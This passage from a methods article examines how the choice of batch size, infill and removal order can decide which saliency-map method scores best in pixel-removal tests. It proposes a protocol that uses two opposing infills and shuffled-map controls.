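Wickstrøm and colleagues combined three batch sizes, three infills and the choice of whether to rescale the map into 18 settings, all based on common practice. They then searched for the setting that gave a chosen method the largest lead over the other two methods. The table shows the scores on a set of small chest X-rays. Lower scores are better.

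| Setting chosen to favour | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method could rank first. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the gradient ranked first under all three chosen settings, but the search reduced its lead over Kernel SHAP from 3.8 to 0.5 points.

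A researcher can run the same search by hand, without cheating, by trying a few infills and keeping the one that gives "sensible" results.

Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking the methods under every setting and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to favour a method by choosing the setting, though someone still has to decide which settings to include. Averaging can't cancel a bias that all the settings share. Their 18 settings all remove the most important pixels first, and none fills in the removed pixels by interpolation, so a preference for smooth or for fine-grained maps could survive the averaging.

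### A protocol with a texture-matched control

Each remedy leaves some effect of texture behind, and the direction of that effect depends on the remedy. A sensible protocol therefore uses two infills with opposite tendencies and checks both against shuffled maps:

1. Write down all the settings before computing any scores, including the batch size, the order of tied pixels and the treatment of negative values. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for the assumptions behind a saliency map, which can serve as a model.
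2. Choose the removal unit to suit the question. Tiles are enough to decide between the dog and the lawn, and single pixels are only worth the extra artefact if fine detail matters.
3. Fill the gaps once with the mean colour and once with noisy linear interpolation. For a vision transformer, drop patches instead of interpolating.
4. Run both removal orders with each infill.
5. Repeat every run with five shuffled maps from the same method, after the same smoothing and tiling, and subtract their average score image by image.
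6. Publish the scores before and after subtraction, the total variation of each method's masks (as Song and colleagues advise for ROAR), and the share of images on which each method wins.
7. Call one method better only if it leads with both infills and in both orders.

This takes 24 removal runs per method and no retraining. At the speeds Rong and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the runs would take roughly ten minutes, compared with 65 minutes for a single ROAR evaluation. The shuffled maps need no extra computation because the method has already produced them for the other images.

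If a smooth map leads in least-important-first removal with the mean colour but loses its lead with interpolation, its advantage probably came from the edges. If it leads in most-important-first removal only with interpolation, the more likely reason is that the infill restored the gaps left by the scattered map. In either case the result should count as a draw, and a developer who has to choose between the two maps would do better to test them on images where the evidence is known.
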